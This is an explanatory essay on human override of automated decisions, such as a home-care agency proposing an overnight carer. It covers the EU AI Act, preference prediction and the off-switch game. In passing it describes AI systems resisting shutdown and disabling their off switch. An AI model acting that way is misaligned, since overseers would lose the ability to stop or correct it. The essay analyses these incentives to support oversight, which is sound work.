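# Human override of automated decisions when the affected person's wishes are uncertain

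## What an override is and whose wishes it should serve

In a human override, a person stops, reverses or replaces a decision that an automated system has made or proposed. Hospitals, employers, lenders and public agencies use such systems to make or recommend decisions about individuals, and lawmakers have made the override one of the main safeguards against the systems' mistakes. The European Union's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to decide not to use it, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it in a safe state, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator.

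Under Article 14, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A decision can serve that purpose and still go against the person's wishes. Suppose a home-care agency's system proposes sending a competent overnight carer to an 84-year-old woman, and the proposal is lawful. Whether it is a good proposal depends largely on whether she wants anyone in the house at night, and her wishes on this are uncertain. She, her son or a case worker can override it.

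### The three roles

Every override involves a system, an overrider who can override it, and an affected person whose life the decision changes. If the woman cancels the carer herself, she is both overrider and affected person, so there are only two parties. If her son or the case worker cancels, there are three parties, and the overrider is a proxy, someone who decides on her behalf.

What an override reveals about the affected person's wishes depends on whether she or someone else makes it. If the woman cancels, that is direct evidence of what she wants, though she may have misunderstood the offer. Her son's cancellation may reflect what he thinks she wants, perhaps because she told him, or what he wants himself, such as saving the fee.

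Law and research have mostly concentrated on the person who overrides the decision. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal study of oversight law, points out that the AI Act requires an organisation using a system to assign its oversight to competent, trained staff with sufficient authority. Those staff will rarely be the people whose lives the system's output changes. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) finds the same focus among academic researchers, who usually ask whether a judge, physician or caseworker exercises sound judgement with a machine's help. Ji would also ask whether the person subject to that judgement can still question and reshape it.

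Some proposals spread the power to override more widely. Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, reviewed European, American and Canadian rules and found that none fully specifies who outside the operating organisation may interrupt a system. He proposes three levels of override for city infrastructure. A duty engineer may pause an algorithm for up to four hours when there is an immediate safety risk. A municipal controller may pause it for up to 72 hours when measures of fairness, accessibility or service cross agreed thresholds. A civic board with community representatives may pause it for up to 30 days for serious or persistent harm. Even under this scheme, a resident who objects cannot pause the algorithm herself and must rely on others to do so.

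### Forms of override

An overrider can stop a proposed action, replace it with another, reverse it after it has taken effect, or shut the whole system down. In the home-care case, the woman might cancel the carer or ask for a late-evening visit instead. After a week of overnight care, she might appeal and have the arrangement ended. Shutting the system down would also halt the agency's decisions about every other client.

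Stopping an automated decision requires less of a human than replacing it. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, use a route planner to illustrate how much a human can be involved. The driver may only be able to accept or reject a single route, may choose among several, or may work with the machine throughout, on details such as departure time and the number of stops. A driver can reject a bad route after recognising only that something is wrong with it, but has to be able to do some of the planning to supply a better one.

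An override that only stops a machine leaves nothing in place of what it stopped. In the formal model that Chiodo and colleagues use, a machine that receives the emergency-stop symbol halts with no output. That may be harmless for a route planner, since the driver can look at a map, but it leaves a woman who did want company at night alone in her house. Mushkani therefore pairs each override with a fallback that engineers have tested beforehand. For instance, when someone overrides the automatic heating in a community building, the heating stays on and holds a minimum temperature while vulnerable people are inside.

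The timing of an override also determines what happens when nobody acts. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) separates a "gate", where the system cannot proceed without a human's contribution, from a "switch", where it proceeds unless a human intervenes. An older scale of automation places the two on neighbouring steps. At level five the computer acts if the human approves, and at level six it gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux argue that this is a difference in kind. In the carer example, a gate means she comes only after someone has agreed, while a switch means she comes unless someone cancels before the evening. If the woman is asleep and her son has not seen the message, a stranger will enter the house only under the switch.

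Reversal on appeal comes later still. The agency can cancel the remaining nights and refund the fee, but it cannot undo a night the woman spent awake listening to someone move about downstairs. A reversal does at least change the particular decision. Baum and Laux describe periodic audits in which a reviewer reads the logs and adjusts the system's settings. These audits are a form of oversight but not an override, because they change only later decisions.

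### Binding and advisory overrides

An override is binding if the system carries it out even when it estimates that a different decision is right, and advisory if the system treats it only as evidence. Suppose the woman presses "cancel". If her override is binding, the carer does not come. If it is advisory, the system lowers its estimate of how likely she is to want a carer, but may still send one.

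A person can be formally in charge of a machine and still be unable to take control of it. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) cites the Boeing 737 Max, whose automation kept pushing the aircraft's nose down while the pilots tried to regain control. Two aircraft crashed and 346 people died. The paper draws on such cases for a design rule, "Defer to People", under which users must always be able to take full control. Its main argument is that people are responsible for the outcome even while the automation is flying. That is a good reason to give pilots a binding override, but a weaker reason to give a case worker one. The woman would have to live with the result, and the case worker's responsibility for it doesn't mean it is what she wanted.

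European regulators similarly distinguish real from nominal control. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, placing a person between a system and its effects does not take the system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot in fact overturn the output.

Some powers are binding in one respect and advisory in another. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), a paper on AI diagnosis in sub-Saharan Africa, proposes that a patient or clinician should be able to demand review by a human professional before anyone acts on a machine's diagnosis. The patient's demand would force the system to wait, but the reviewer would decide what happens next and might confirm the machine's diagnosis. Legal rights to human review often work this way, and they are easily mistaken for a right to refuse.

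English law already draws much the same distinction between relatives. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, whoever makes a decision for a person who cannot make it herself must take into account the views of those who care for her or take an interest in her welfare, where consulting them is practicable and appropriate. A son consulted in this way gives advice. If his mother earlier granted him a lasting power of attorney over her welfare, he can make the decision himself, though he may know no more about her than he would without that power. He must act in her best interests and within any limits she wrote in, and carers generally have no authority under the Act to go against his decision.

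### Two reasons to defer

Deference is a system's choice to leave a decision to a human when it could have acted on its own estimate. One reason to defer, which doesn't depend on a theory of rights, is that the human may have information that the system lacks. Mushkani simulated a community centre whose heating schedule turned the temperature down at 20:00 although older people stayed until 22:00. Staff could see that the room was full, but the schedule had no such input. In the simulation, letting staff override the schedule removed two hours of discomfort and used an extra 77 kilowatt-hours of energy.

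The other reason is that the human may hold decision authority, the recognised right to have the final say on a given kind of decision. That right does not depend on being better informed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) draws a parallel distinction between theoretical authorities, such as a doctor giving a diagnosis, whose judgements are reasons to believe something, and practical authorities, whose directives are reasons to act. On the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account, a practical authority's directive also excludes some of the reasons against following it. For example, an employee whose manager assigns a task is not entitled to reopen the question of whether another task would be more efficient, but may still object that the task is dangerous, because a manager's authority does not extend that far.

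In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) warns against inferring a right to rule from knowledge, and asks the would-be expert ruler, "what makes you boss?" A doctor's right to operate, he notes, comes mainly from the patient's consent, not the doctor's expertise. Estlund is writing about government, where the source of authority is hard to find because most citizens never consented to it. The point is easier to accept about a woman's own home. Predicting her wishes better than her son could, or better than she could explain them herself, would not give a system the right to decide who sleeps there.

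The two reasons are partly connected. Estlund also argues that a jury's verdict binds people, within limits, even when it is wrong, but that it would not if trials had no tendency to reach the right answer. By the same reasoning, a proxy might keep their authority after any single mistake, but they would be hard to defend as the rightful decider if their decisions bore no relation to what the affected person wanted.

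Both reasons often favour the same person. If the woman is able to decide and cancels the carer because a stranger in the house keeps her awake, she knows something about her nights that is not in any care record, and the choice is hers. The system should accept her decision for either reason alone.

If she can no longer make this decision, the person with the better information may not be the one with the authority to decide. Say her son holds the power of attorney but lives abroad, while a neighbour who looks in every evening has heard her ask for company at night. A system that deferred only to the better-informed person would follow the neighbour, who has no right to decide. If it deferred only to authority, it would carry out the son's instruction and might never tell him what the neighbour heard. The Mental Capacity Act sensibly lets the son decide but requires him to consider his mother's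 wishes and, where practicable and appropriate, consult people like the neighbour. As a welfare attorney, he may act only when she lacks capacity for the decision or he reasonably believes that she does.

A human's information gives a system reason to defer only while it adds to what the system knows, so this reason weakens as the system's estimate improves. The off-switch game relies on this reason. In this model, a system chooses between acting, switching itself off and proposing an action to a human who can stop it. The human's authority does not weaken in the same way as a reason to defer, and it is the stronger ground for making an override binding.

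### Wishes, estimates and the carer's value

From here on, a person's "wishes" means what she would choose for herself if she were informed and able to choose. Her wishes can differ from what she says today, if she has misunderstood the offer, and from what other people think is good for her. While she has capacity, the Mental Capacity Act protects her freedom to make choices others think are bad for her, since an unwise decision is not in itself proof that she cannot decide. Once she lacks capacity, the Act requires a decision in her best interests, and the decision-maker must consider her "past and present wishes and feelings" among other things.

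The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, in *General comment No. 1* (2014), rejects the best-interests standard for adults. When significant efforts fail to establish what a person wants, it asks for the "best interpretation of will and preferences", and it insists on people's right to take risks and make mistakes. Skowron (2019), in *Giving substance to ‘the best interpretation of will and preferences’*, argues that the best interpretation is not simply the most accurate one. Wishes also change, so it matters whether "a person's wishes" means the earlier or the present ones. For example, a woman who wrote at 70 that she would never have strangers in the house may ask for one at 84.

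A preference model is a system's estimate of what a person wants, together with the probability that the estimate is correct. If a system is 80% sure in each of a hundred similar cases, and its probabilities are accurate, about eighty of those people want what it predicts. The expected value of an action is its average result, found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the products. A coin toss that pays £4 on heads and costs £2 on tails has an expected value of £1.

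A system is corrigible if it lets authorised people stop, correct or change it and does not work against them when they do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, introduced the idea of corrigibility in a report it announced in *New paper* (2014), reasoning that rational agents have default incentives to resist being shut down or having their preferences changed.

In the home-care case, a carer is worth +10 to the woman if she wants one and −30 if she does not, compared with a night without a carer. The units are arbitrary, but an unwanted carer harms her three times as much as a wanted one benefits her. The agency's preference model estimates an 80% probability that she wants the carer. The system has made its proposal, but no carer has set out yet, and the woman, her son or the case worker may still override the proposal.

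## Estimating what the affected person wants

The agency's system estimates an 80% chance that the 84-year-old woman wants an overnight carer. To produce such an estimate, a system has to rank the evidence about her, turn it into a probability, check its probabilities against what people turn out to want, and record what remains uncertain. The main evidence on how well this works comes from medicine, because doctors often have to treat patients who can no longer speak for themselves. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) reports that when a key decision is due, a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults lack the capacity to make it.

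### Ranking the evidence

If the woman can make the decision, the best evidence of what she wants is what she says now, and the system should ask her. For patients who cannot decide, Funer and Hempeler set out a widely accepted order. Doctors and relatives first look for wishes the patient expressed earlier, ideally in an advance directive, a written instruction for a time when she can no longer decide. If they find none, they infer what she would choose from her values, past choices and remarks on related subjects. If they don't know these either, they decide according to her best interests.

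Statistics about similar people can also help infer what the woman would choose, but they should usually count for less than evidence about her. If she sent a night nurse away after an operation at 79, that is more informative than the share of clients over 80 who accept one.

Funer and Hempeler put a written instruction above any prediction because it is direct evidence of a preference the patient formed, and because writing it was also a decision. They quote the philosophers Buchanan and Brock, who call advance directives "performative, not merely evidentiary". A valid written refusal that fits the situation should settle the matter. If a system treated the refusal as one more data point, the fact that 90% of similar patients accept the treatment might outweigh it. Many directives are too vague or concern some other situation, and then the system has to estimate what the patient wants.

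A system can also acknowledge a person's statement without changing its output much. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four language models two patient cases and added statements such as a preference for quality of life over length of life. The models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but the aggressiveness of the treatment they recommended changed by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale. A small shift may be right where one treatment is clearly better, and two cases are too few to rank the models. The test is easy to repeat on any system by changing only the person's statement and checking whether the estimate changes.

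### Turning evidence into a probability

The calculation starts from a base rate, the share of comparable people who want the thing in question. Suppose that of 200 clients in the woman's situation, 100 want an overnight carer and 100 do not. She once told an assessor that she slept better when her sister stayed. Suppose also that 60 of the clients who want a carer say something like this, as do 15 of those who do not. Then 60 of the 75 clients who say it, or 80%, want a carer.

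The system can add more evidence in the same way, but only if it is new. If the son reports the same remark about the sister and the system counts it as independent evidence, the estimate rises to 94% even though nobody has learned anything more about his mother.

When there are many kinds of evidence, nobody can supply these proportions by hand, so researchers train models on survey answers. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025) used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used information that hospitals are likely to have on record, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. When tested on people whose data was not used in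 training, the best model averaged 70.6% accuracy, and all three were more accurate than the participants' own partners.

Language models can make similar predictions from a person's earlier choices. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, tested GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, on 50 synthetic patients generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each patient answered 48 questions, choosing between two treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's answers, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy. When the researchers varied the number of sample answers, accuracy was 53% with five, barely better than chance, and 64% with ten, after which it levelled off. GPT-4 did better when the two treatments were clearly different,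 but those are also the questions on which a person who knows the patient would need the least help.

### What 70% accuracy is worth

An accuracy of 70% means little unless compared with the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. In *Older adults' medical preferences for the end of life*, Vilpert, Meier and colleagues (2023) found that 58.6% of 1,430 respondents to the Swiss survey wanted resuscitation, so guessing "resuscitate" for everyone would have been right that often. An accuracy of 70.6% is a gain of 12 correct predictions per hundred people over that baseline.

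The gain may be smaller. In *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023) weighted the survey's answers to represent the Swiss population aged 58 and over, and estimated that 65.2% wanted resuscitation. That would leave a gain of about five per hundred. Both comparisons are rough because the research teams selected respondents differently. Swissinfo's *Swiss overestimate survival chances after resuscitation* reports another survey in which 80% wanted resuscitation. In that sample, a predictor with 70% accuracy would have done worse than always guessing that the person wanted it.

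Vilpert and colleagues also asked about life-prolonging treatment for someone very unlikely to regain mental capacity, and 92.2% preferred to forgo it. A predictor that was right 90% of the time would therefore be less accurate than assuming that everyone would forgo it. But that assumption is wrong for all of the 7.8% who want treatment. A predictor's ability to identify some of those people matters more than a percentage point or two of overall accuracy.

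Accuracy is also limited because people do not always give the same answer twice. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes "digital twins", language-model simulations of particular people, each drawing on more than 500 of the person's answers. The twins scored 71.7% on average, about 87.7% of what the people scored when they answered the same questions again. The people's own score was therefore about 82%, so a predictor that scored 80% would have been close to the limit.

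A simulation's accuracy is easy to confuse with its accuracy relative to how consistently participants repeat their own answers. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, cite interview-based simulations that reached about 85% of participants' own consistency, then discuss what "85% accuracy" would mean for patients. If participants repeated 80% of their answers, the simulations' accuracy would be only 68%.

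### Checking the probabilities

A system that has to decide whether to act also needs to know how far it can trust each estimate. Its probabilities are calibrated if, at every level, they match the share of people who do want what it predicts. To check this, the agency would group people by the system's estimate and count how many in each group turned out to want a carer. These invented figures show an overconfident system:

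| System's estimate | People in group | Predicted to want a carer | Actually wanted a carer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 59 |
| 70% | 100 | 70 | 66 |
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 68 |
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 74 |

If the 80% estimate for the woman came from this system, the chance that she wants a carer would be closer to 68%. If a wanted carer is worth +10 and an unwanted one −30, sending a carer is worth +2 on average at 80% but −2.8 at 68%, so the correction reverses the decision.

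In an experiment on organ donation reported in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), 59% of the human participants chose to be donors, compared with 71% of the digital twins used to predict their choices. Most of the difference may have come from the version in which people were donors unless they opted out, where the shares were 61% for the participants and 88% for the twins.

*Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, reports a second GPT-4 experiment, in which the model predicted which of two kidneys each of 605 synthetic transplant patients would choose and rated its confidence. After seeing one earlier choice, it was right 75.5% of the time, and its average confidence was 75.6 out of 100. After seeing five, it was right 80.0% of the time, and its average confidence was about 79. These averages match closely, but the model could still be overconfident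 in its most confident predictions and underconfident in its least confident ones. Detecting that requires comparing confidence with accuracy at each confidence level, as in the table.

A well-calibrated estimate isn't necessarily useful. A system that gave every Swiss respondent a 58.6% chance of wanting resuscitation would be perfectly calibrated for that sample, but a doctor would learn nothing from it about her own patient.

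Figures that are accurate for a whole population can also be wrong for part of it. Vilpert and colleagues found that Italian speakers were 24.8 percentage points more likely than otherwise similar German speakers to want resuscitation, while people over 75 were 20.4 points less likely than those aged 58 to 64. Only 48 of the 1,430 respondents came from the Italian-speaking region, so a model could be badly wrong about that group with hardly any effect on its overall results.

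### When nobody can confirm the answer

A calibration check needs known outcomes, and no hospital record contains what an unconscious patient wanted. For many medical events, outcomes are easy to get. *Prediction of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest in older patients with insomnia*, for example, sorted people into tenths by predicted risk and compared each tenth's prediction with the share who went on to have an arrest.

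Earp and colleagues explain why this gap is hard to close. The patient may have left no record of her views, and nobody can ask her now. If doctors withhold treatment and she dies, she cannot say whether they were right. If she recovers, the illness may have changed her, so her answer may differ from the one she would have given before.

They propose two substitute tests. In the first, researchers put detailed hypothetical scenarios to people who still have capacity and compare their answers with the predictions of relatives, algorithms or any other method. In the second, researchers study people who are close to losing capacity, make predictions from earlier data alone, and compare these with the wishes people state shortly before losing capacity and, where relevant, after recovering it. The second test is closer to the real situation, but it excludes anyone who loses capacity without warning,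 and the follow-up after recovery excludes everyone who dies.

The test of the Swiss predictor used people's answers to hypothetical questions, so it can be no better than those answers. Meier and colleagues note that fewer than 8% of 70-year-olds in Switzerland survive resuscitation outside a hospital. Only 9.3% of respondents knew that the chance was below 25%, and those who knew were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse resuscitation. A predictor could reproduce the survey answers perfectly and still be wrong about what many of these people would choose if they were informed.

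Researchers also have to decide what counts as a correct prediction. Earp and colleagues want a predictor to identify the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if she would have refused it. For example, she might reject an intravenous drug only because of a morbid fear of needles. The aim is reasonable, but it makes the predictor harder to test than one that predicts her choice, which her answer can prove wrong. If she disagrees with a prediction about her deeper values, its defenders can always attribute her answer to fear.

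Using a predictor can contaminate the data needed to test it. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem in forecasts that treatment will fail. When doctors withdraw treatment because of such a forecast and the patient dies, the death is recorded as confirming the forecast. Similarly, if a home-care system never offered carers to people over 80, its records would include nobody over 80 who had accepted one.

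### Whether a personal predictor adds anything

Earp and colleagues propose predicting an individual patient's wishes by further training (fine-tuning) a language model on her own emails, medical records, questionnaire answers and similar material. In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that such a predictor fails whether or not that material contains relevant evidence of her wishes. If it does, her family and doctors would do better to read the evidence itself, with its date and context. Otherwise, the model will still produce an answer based on patterns in its general training data, and the family may mistake that answer for hers.

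Marchegiani's main example is Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. In one version of the case, Alice belonged for most of her life to a church that regards withdrawing life support from paralysed people as a sin, and she often repeated its teaching. More recently she told a friend she had doubts, but she still gave her family the old view because she feared their judgement. A fine-tuned model would probably reproduce the view that appears most often in her messages. Marchegiani would instead use a search tool that retrieves Alice's statements on both sides, word for word and with their dates and sources, for her family and doctors to weigh. She concedes that this exposes more of Alice's private life, and other people's, than a prediction would.

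Evidence of what a person wants can fall between an explicit statement of their wishes and a guess based on what similar people want. Few people describe what they would want in the exact situation they end up in, but many have made choices that bear on it. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a small neural network fitted to 20 of each respondent's moral choices predicted the same person's further choices about 82% of the time. The 20 choices did not include the answers being predicted, so a search tool could not have retrieved those answers. The choices were still the respondent's own, so the predictions did not rest merely on what similar people want. Predicting someone's choices about their own treatment may be harder.

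The same experiment also partly supports Marchegiani. Language models given the 20 choices as examples in their instructions hardly improved. Fine-tuning might work better, but giving a language model evidence doesn't guarantee that it will use it.

Her complaint about hidden sources also stands. A system can partly address it by showing the statements that bear on the decision next to its probability, and by plainly labelling any estimate that rests only on group data. A group estimate labelled this way can be useful even when there is no personal evidence, because someone still has to decide and relatives misjudge the patient's wishes in about a third of hypothetical cases. In Alice's case, the family should see both sets of statements, because a single confident figure would hide the most important fact about her wishes, which is that they were changing.

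### Wishes that change

Alice's change of mind is not unusual. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed 25 studies that asked patients about their goals or treatment preferences at least twice. In ten of them, at least half the patients changed their answer. Changes were linked to health, emotional state and how well patients understood their prognosis. Age and gender made no difference in any study that examined them.

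These figures probably overstate how often people settle on a new view. The reviewers counted any change during a study, so a patient who wavered once and then returned to her first answer counts as unstable. Among the better studies, the share of patients who changed their answers rose by about seven percentage points with each additional round of questions. Some of these changes also reflect the ordinary inconsistency that appears whenever people answer the same question twice.

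Some wishes last longer than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks. The importance they gave to extending life was stable in only 61% of them, while the importance of comfort, independence and three other aims was stable in at least 80%. Murali and colleagues found that goals changed about as often as specific preferences, so a system can't avoid outdated preferences by storing broad goals and deriving treatments from them. The researchers recommend preparing patients and families to decide when the time comes, and relying less on documents. For a system, this means giving old statements less weight and asking again after events such as a hospital stay or a new prognosis.

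While the woman can decide for herself, her present wish is the one that counts. A change of mind becomes a problem if it comes after she has lost capacity. Suppose she has dementia by 84 and asks for the night-time company that she ruled out in writing at 70. Funer and Hempeler argue that a considered instruction has a standing that a later remark made without capacity does not, because the instruction is an act of self-determination. But she is the one lying awake, and at 70 she could not have known what her nights would be like. Earp and colleagues aim their predictor at former wishes, though they accept that present attitudes may deserve consideration in their own right.

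The system should report both probabilities, with their dates, to whoever has the authority to choose between her earlier and present wishes. It should not average them. If there is a 10% chance that she wanted a carer when she wrote the note and an 85% chance that she wants one now, the average is about 48%, which doesn't describe her wishes at either time. The case for following her present request for a carer is strong because the agency can end the arrangement after one bad night. It would be weaker if she had refused life support in writing and now seemed to accept it without understanding the question.

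### Recording what is still unknown

The same probability can rest on very different evidence. A system may estimate an 80% chance that a client would accept a carer because it has a lot of data about her and the evidence is mixed. It may give another client the same figure only because 80% of similar clients accept one. A short conversation might move the second estimate to 5% or 99% but barely change the first. The system should therefore store the evidence behind each estimate, how old that evidence is, and how many comparable people the estimate is based on.

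It should also store the situation to which the estimate applies. The Swiss survey asked about resuscitation without specifying the person's state of health, and a majority wanted it. Vilpert and colleagues point out that most people refuse it when researchers name a condition such as terminal cancer or advanced dementia. In *Patient preference predictors revisited*, Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025) note that no hospital had adopted a preference predictor 18 years after the idea first appeared, and they blame this on neglect of setting, timing and relationships.

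The woman's record might show an 80% chance that she wants an overnight carer, based on one remark to an assessor in the spring and the choices of 200 similar clients. It should also show that the remark was about her sister, not a stranger, and that nobody has yet asked her about a carer.

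## Deciding whether to act, ask or wait

The agency's system estimates an 80% chance that the woman wants an overnight carer. It can send one, drop the idea, or propose it to her and wait for an answer. Suppose she is able to decide and only she can override the system, so she is both the overrider and the affected person.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model this choice as a game between a human and a robot. The robot's goal is to produce as much value as possible for the human, but it is uncertain how much its proposed action is worth to her. It moves first and has three options:

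- act at once, without giving her a chance to stop it;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- tell her what it proposes and wait, after which she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

"The Off-Switch Game" examines whether a robot would have any reason to leave its off switch working. In the paper's model, a robot that disables the switch is choosing to act immediately, which is also what a system does when it goes ahead without asking.

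If the agency's system sends the carer at once, there is an 80% chance that the woman wants the carer, which is worth +10, and a 20% chance that she doesn't, which is worth −30. The average is +2, compared with 0 for switching off. If the system waits and the woman always decides correctly, she accepts a carer she wants and cancels one she doesn't. Her veto replaces the possible loss of 30 with 0, which raises the average by 6 to +8.

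The argument works for any action. The action is worth some amount U to her, which she knows and the system does not. Acting at once yields U, and switching off yields 0. A rational human, meaning one who always picks what is better for her, lets the action go ahead when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting yields whichever of U and 0 is larger. Waiting is therefore at least as good on average as acting or switching off. It is strictly better than both if the system gives some probability to the action being good for her and some to its being bad. This is the paper's main theorem, and it holds however confident the system is. At 98% confidence, sending the carer at once is worth 9.2 and waiting is worth 9.8.

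The theorem is closely related to an older result about the value of information, which is how much a piece of information can be expected to improve a decision's outcome. Free information never has a negative expected value for someone who handles it correctly, because they can always make the choice they would have made without it. In the game, the system learns from the woman's yes or no whether U is positive or negative.

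The theorem also assumes that her veto reflects her wishes. If a faulty phone line cancelled one carer in five at random, waiting would be worth 80% of 2, or 1.6, less than sending the carer at once. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, a robot that models the human as a source of random interruptions never does better by waiting.

### When she may answer wrongly

The woman may misread the message or answer it half asleep. Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether or not she wants a carer. A wanted carer then comes with probability 1 − e, which contributes 8(1 − e) to the average, and an unwanted carer comes with probability e, which contributes −6e. Waiting for her answer is therefore worth 8 − 14e. Acting at once is worth 2, so the system should ask her if e is below 6/14, or about 43%.

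If the system is 98% confident, waiting is worth 9.8 − 10.4e and acting is worth 9.2, so waiting wins only if e is below about 6%. The same calculation at other confidence levels gives these figures:

| Chance she wants a carer | Best result without asking | Waiting, if she never errs | Waiting wins if her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 (no carer) | 5 | 25% |
| 75% | 0 (either choice) | 7.5 | 50% |
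| 80% | 2 (send carer) | 8 | 43% |
| 90% | 6 (send carer) | 9 | 25% |
| 98% | 9.2 (send carer) | 9.8 | 6% |

Her answer is most useful when the estimated chance that she wants a carer is 75%, although uncertainty about her wishes is greatest at 50%. At 50%, sending nobody is a reasonable fallback, because an unwanted carer does much more harm than a wanted one does good. At 75%, sending a carer and sending nobody are equally good on average, so there is no such fallback. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for language-model systems, gives the general rule that a system should defer wherever its own expected loss exceeds the human's expected loss plus the loss caused by asking, rather than wherever it is most uncertain.

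A false block stops an action the person wanted, and a missed block lets through one she did not want. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows the rates of these two errors to differ and calculates the value of waiting for any belief the system might hold. The calculation needs only five numbers: the probability that the action is good for her, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and her chance of deciding correctly in each case.

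If the woman refuses a carer she wants at rate f and fails to refuse one she doesn't want at rate m, waiting for her answer is worth 8(1 − f) − 6m. If she politely says yes to everything, f = 0 and m = 1, so waiting is worth 2, the same as sending the carer without asking. If she says no to everything, f = 1 and m = 0, so waiting is worth 0, which is worse than not asking. But the agency should be slow to treat repeated refusals as mistakes, since she may not want strangers in her house.

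Some people make mistakes too often to be given an override. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the child an off switch, because it is clear what the car should do and the toddler could hardly tell whether something was wrong with its driving. They add that this argument rests on the child's limited reasoning and would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

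Overconfidence can make a system skip questions it should ask. Suppose it gives a 98% probability when the accurate figure is 80%, and the woman errs 10% of the time. It calculates that acting is worth 9.2 and waiting about 8.8, so it sends the carer. On average, acting is actually worth 2 and waiting 6.6. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

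### A threshold for a range of values

In the carer example, the proposal has only two possible values. More often, an action might be slightly good, very good or anything in between. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this as a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The mean is the system's best estimate of what the action is worth to the human, and the standard deviation measures how unsure the system is of that estimate.

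They also assume that people make more mistakes when little is at stake. The human approves an action worth u with probability 1/(1 + exp(−u/β)), where β measures how noisy her choices are. If β is close to 0, she almost never errs, and if it is very large, her choices are almost random. She approves an action worth 2 about 88% of the time when β = 1, but only 62% of the time when β = 4.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove exactly when such a system should wait. Their paper is mainly about several systems acting together, but its result for a single system is that waiting is at least as good as the alternatives only if

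|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

Take an action with μ = 1 and σ = 2. If β = 1, the right-hand side is 4/2 = 2, which is more than 1, so the system waits. If β = 4, it is 4/8 = 0.5, which is less than 1, so the system acts without asking, despite a 31% chance that the action is bad for the human. If μ were −1 instead, the system would drop the action without asking the noisier human (β = 4), and she might lose something she wanted.

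The proof covers only the cases where the human would stop the action, since waiting and acting otherwise give the same result. For a positive mean, stopping an action worth u saves −u if u is negative and loses u if it is positive. The researchers weight each value by how likely it is and by the human's chance of stopping the action. That chance is exp(−u/2β) multiplied by a factor that is the same for u and −u. Multiplying a bell curve by exp(−u/2β) gives, apart from a constant, another bell curve of the same width, centred σ²/(2β) lower. If the new centre is 0, the harms the human prevents and the benefits the human blocks cancel out. If it is above 0, the blocked benefits are larger and the system should act.

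The threshold rises with the square of σ, so a system with twice the uncertainty will wait for a human who is four times as noisy. This result assumes that people make fewer errors when more is at stake. If the woman's β were 10, she would turn away a wanted carer, worth +10, about 27% of the time, but accept an unwanted one, worth −30, only 5% of the time. This is plausible if she makes errors because she is nearly indifferent. If she makes them because she misunderstands the offer, they may be just as common when a lot is at stake, and a constant error rate is the safer assumption.

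### What a question costs

If asking burdens the woman by an amount c, waiting is worth 8 − 14e − c. With an error rate e of 10%, the system should ask if c is less than 4.6. At 98% confidence, even a perfectly reliable answer is worth only 0.6, so an afternoon text might be worthwhile but a midnight phone call would not be.

*Value of Information* (2026) describes a procedure for conversational systems to decide whether to ask or act. The system estimates how much the answer to each possible question would improve its decision, then subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest net value, or acts straight away if no question has a positive net value.

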